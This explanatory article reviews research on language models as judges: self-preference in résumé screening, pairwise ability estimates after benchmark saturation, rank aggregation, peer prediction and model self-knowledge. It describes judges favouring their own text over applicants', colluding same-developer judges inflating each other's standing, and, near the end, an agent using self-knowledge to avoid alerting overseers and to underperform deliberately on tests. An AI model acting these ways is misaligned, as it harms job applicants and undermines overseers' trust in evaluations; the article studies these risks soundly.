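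Each of nine models compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same applicant and picked the one it judged stronger. Bias was the share of pairs in which a model picked its own summary minus the share in which it picked the human one. GPT-4o chose its own summary 99% of the time, a bias of 98 points.

Some of that preference may reflect better writing, so the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone, word choice and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still had gaps of 67 to 82 points. A gap of 82 points means that a model chooses its own text 91% of the time. The gap was 28 points for Mistral 7B and 12 for Llama 3.2 3B, and Llama 3.2 1B showed no preference for its own text.

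The researchers also had three of the larger models compare their summaries with one another's. The table shows each model's adjusted preference for its own summaries, in points.

| Judge | Over human text | Over GPT-4o's | Over DeepSeek-V3's | Over Llama 3.3 70B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +82 | – | −18 | +5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +72 | +12 | – | +16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +79 | +2 | −3 | – |

The large gaps against human text may not be self-preference. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, so it would probably have preferred them to the human ones too. The experiment never had a judge compare another model's text with a person's, so it can't distinguish a preference for the judge's own writing from a preference for machine writing in general.

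The adjustment for quality is also imperfect, because tone and word choice are only rough signs of good writing. As a further check, 18 people judged samples of the pairs without knowing who wrote them. All three models in the table consistently chose their own summaries over human ones, even when the people preferred the human version. In comparisons between models, no model showed a statistically significant bias when measured against the people's choices.

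The reason for the preference matters less for hiring than for understanding the models. Both summaries in every pair described the same applicant, so a strong preference for either one is not evidence of who would do the job better. This holds even if the model's version was better written, unless the job involves that kind of writing.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five applicants twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the model acting as judge. The judge picked four finalists from these ten résumés. A judge with no preference would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the gap in favour of the model-written versions ranged from 23 to 60 points across occupations, and was largest in sales and accounting.

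The paper says model-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, which understates the gap because the figures are differences between percentages, not ratios. If they compare shares of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means 80% against 20%, so the model-written résumés took an average of 3.2 of the four places and were four times as likely to get one. If they compare the chance that each kind of résumé was selected, the imbalance is even greater.

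Real shortlists would probably be less lopsided, because real applicants differ in experience and many now use various models. The larger models' adjusted preference was also smaller, but still between 47 and 69 points, when a model had only polished the summaries. Telling models to ignore authorship narrowed the gap. Combining a model's vote with those of two small models did too, but small models that choose almost at random would dilute any preference, including a justified one.

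### Ranking models that all pass the test

Developers and regulators often need to know which of several models is the most capable, but benchmarks stop helping once the best models all score close to 100%. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company judged the model's capability mainly from a survey of 16 staff members. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

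Pairwise judging is an alternative that predicts how models will do on hard tasks from how they solve easy ones. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested it in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). They treated benchmark questions as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all answered them correctly. The judge compared transcripts of correct solutions to these questions, so it could not rely on the number of right answers. The researchers then used older models of known ability as reference points to convert the judge's preferences into ability estimates.

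To check the estimates, the researchers measured each new model's ability on the remaining, harder questions. They used item response theory, which places models and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ facing a question of difficulty b has this chance of success:

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

Across 16 models, pairwise judging estimated ability with a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units. When a model's ability matches a question's difficulty, its true chance of answering correctly is 50%, but overestimating its ability by these amounts would give predictions of roughly 62% and 76%.

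This baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than their predecessors. A forecast that continued the recent trend would be a harder test. Pairwise judging had lower error than the baseline in coding, cybersecurity, mathematics and science, but the difference was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity. The method's results held up for models much more capable than the reference models. In coding, it also beat the baseline for all six closed models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

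The method is least dependable when a new kind of model arrives, which is when a developer most needs a warning. It assumes that the link between how a model solves easy tasks and how well it does on hard ones stays the same across generations. This assumption failed in early 2025, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. The judge underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An error of 2.5 units can turn a true 78% chance of success into a predicted 22%. Hiding the reasoning from the judge about halved the squared error, but the estimates were still far too low.

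None of this requires the judge to know its own rank. But if it compares its own transcripts with another model's, self-preference can affect the result, as it can in any other grading.

### Combining the rankings of several models

Combining a biased judge's rankings with those of other models can reduce the judge's influence. The résumé experiment is a small example, because both models in each pair judged the same contest. This table shows the unadjusted preferences, converted to the share of pairs in which each judge picked the first model's text.

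| Contest | First model as judge | Second model as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 against GPT-4o | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-4o against Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 53% | 69% |

GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's text even more often than DeepSeek did, so DeepSeek's apparent preference for its own text in that contest can be explained without favouritism.

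The Bradley–Terry model turns such results into a single ranking. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s<sub>A</sub> / (s<sub>A</sub> + s<sub>B</sub>)

If Llama's strength is set at 1, the averages in the table fit strengths of about 2.5 for DeepSeek and 1.4 for GPT-4o. At those strengths, DeepSeek would beat GPT-4o 64% of the time and Llama 71% of the time, close to the observed 67% and 69%. When models have different specialities, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, and a single strength per model cannot describe that pattern.

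Averaging two judges cancels their self-preference only if both favor their own text by about the same amount. It does not remove preferences that the judges share. If the human summaries were added to this ranking, they would probably finish last by a wide margin, because each of the three judges strongly preferred its own text to them.

Some methods give more weight to judges that rank highly themselves. Each model divides one vote among the others, and a model's weight is the total of the votes it receives, each multiplied by the voter's weight. The calculation repeats until the weights stop changing. These methods assume that a model good at a task is also good at judging it, which is often but not always true.

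Weighting votes by the voter's standing can also strengthen an alliance between models. Suppose four models are equally good. A and B each split their vote evenly among the other three, while C and D, which come from the same developer, each give 0.8 of a vote to the other and 0.1 to each of A and B. With equal weights, C and D each receive 1.47 votes and A and B each receive 0.53, a ratio of 2.75. When votes count in proportion to the voter's standing, the ratio rises to 3.33 because the votes that C and D give each other count for more. Limiting each developer to one judge would prevent this problem, but judges from different developers could still share tastes.

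### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Combining rankings takes the judges' answers as given, whereas peer prediction is meant to give judges a reason to answer carefully, even when nobody knows the correct answers. Economists developed it for cases such as product reviews. The basic idea is to reward reviewers whose answers help predict another reviewer's answers.

Paying reviewers simply for agreeing would not work, because two models that approved everything would always agree. One version therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway:

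reward = agreement on the same item − agreement on different items

Suppose half of a set of answers are correct, and two models each judge correctness with 80% accuracy and independent errors. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their verdicts on two different items match half the time. The expected reward is the difference, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If one model improves its accuracy to 90%, the reward rises to 0.24. A model that approves everything has an expected reward of zero.

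The calculation doesn't require a trusted judge, but it assumes that models agree only because both are responding to the truth. Two models might instead approve only the answers with a confident tone. If half the answers have one and tone is unrelated to correctness, the models agree on every item and on half of the mismatched pairs, so they score 0.50, far more than they scored by judging correctness. Pombal and colleagues found that language models do share such errors.

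Peer prediction also doesn't reward knowledge that the peers lack. A strong model may lose reward for spotting a subtle mistake that weaker models miss, and a model may lose reward for reporting weaknesses that are peculiar to it. The method is therefore better for comparing how well models report common knowledge than for testing whether a model knows something particular about itself. Adding a few items with known answers would show whether high rewards go to accurate answers or to shared errors.

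### The two sides of better self-knowledge

A model that knew its abilities better would be safer in ordinary use. It could avoid damage by declining tasks it was likely to fail, and it could hand over work when a person or another model was sufficiently more likely to succeed. Declining depends on the model's own chance of success, while handing over depends on how that chance compares with the alternative's, so training that improves one decision may leave the other unchanged.

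A model's self-knowledge would also help someone using it to cause harm. An overconfident agent attempts things it can't do, and its failures waste resources and may attract attention. Suppose a criminal gives an agent 100 jobs, of which it can do 20, and each failure independently has a 5% chance of alerting someone. An agent that tries every job fails 80 times and has a 98% chance of causing at least one alert, while an agent that attempts only the 20 jobs it can do has no failures that could alert anyone. Deliberately underperforming on tests also depends on self-knowledge.

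The balance depends partly on the model's other safeguards. If a model reliably refuses harmful requests, its knowledge of whether it could carry them out adds little danger. That knowledge is more useful for misuse when people can remove the refusals, as they often can if the model's weights are available to download.

Developers can get some of the safety benefit without training self-knowledge into the model. A record of past results, or a router that learns from one, can trigger a handover when a new task resembles earlier ones. Developers can keep this system on their own servers and restrict access to it, whereas self-knowledge trained into an open model goes to everyone who downloads it.
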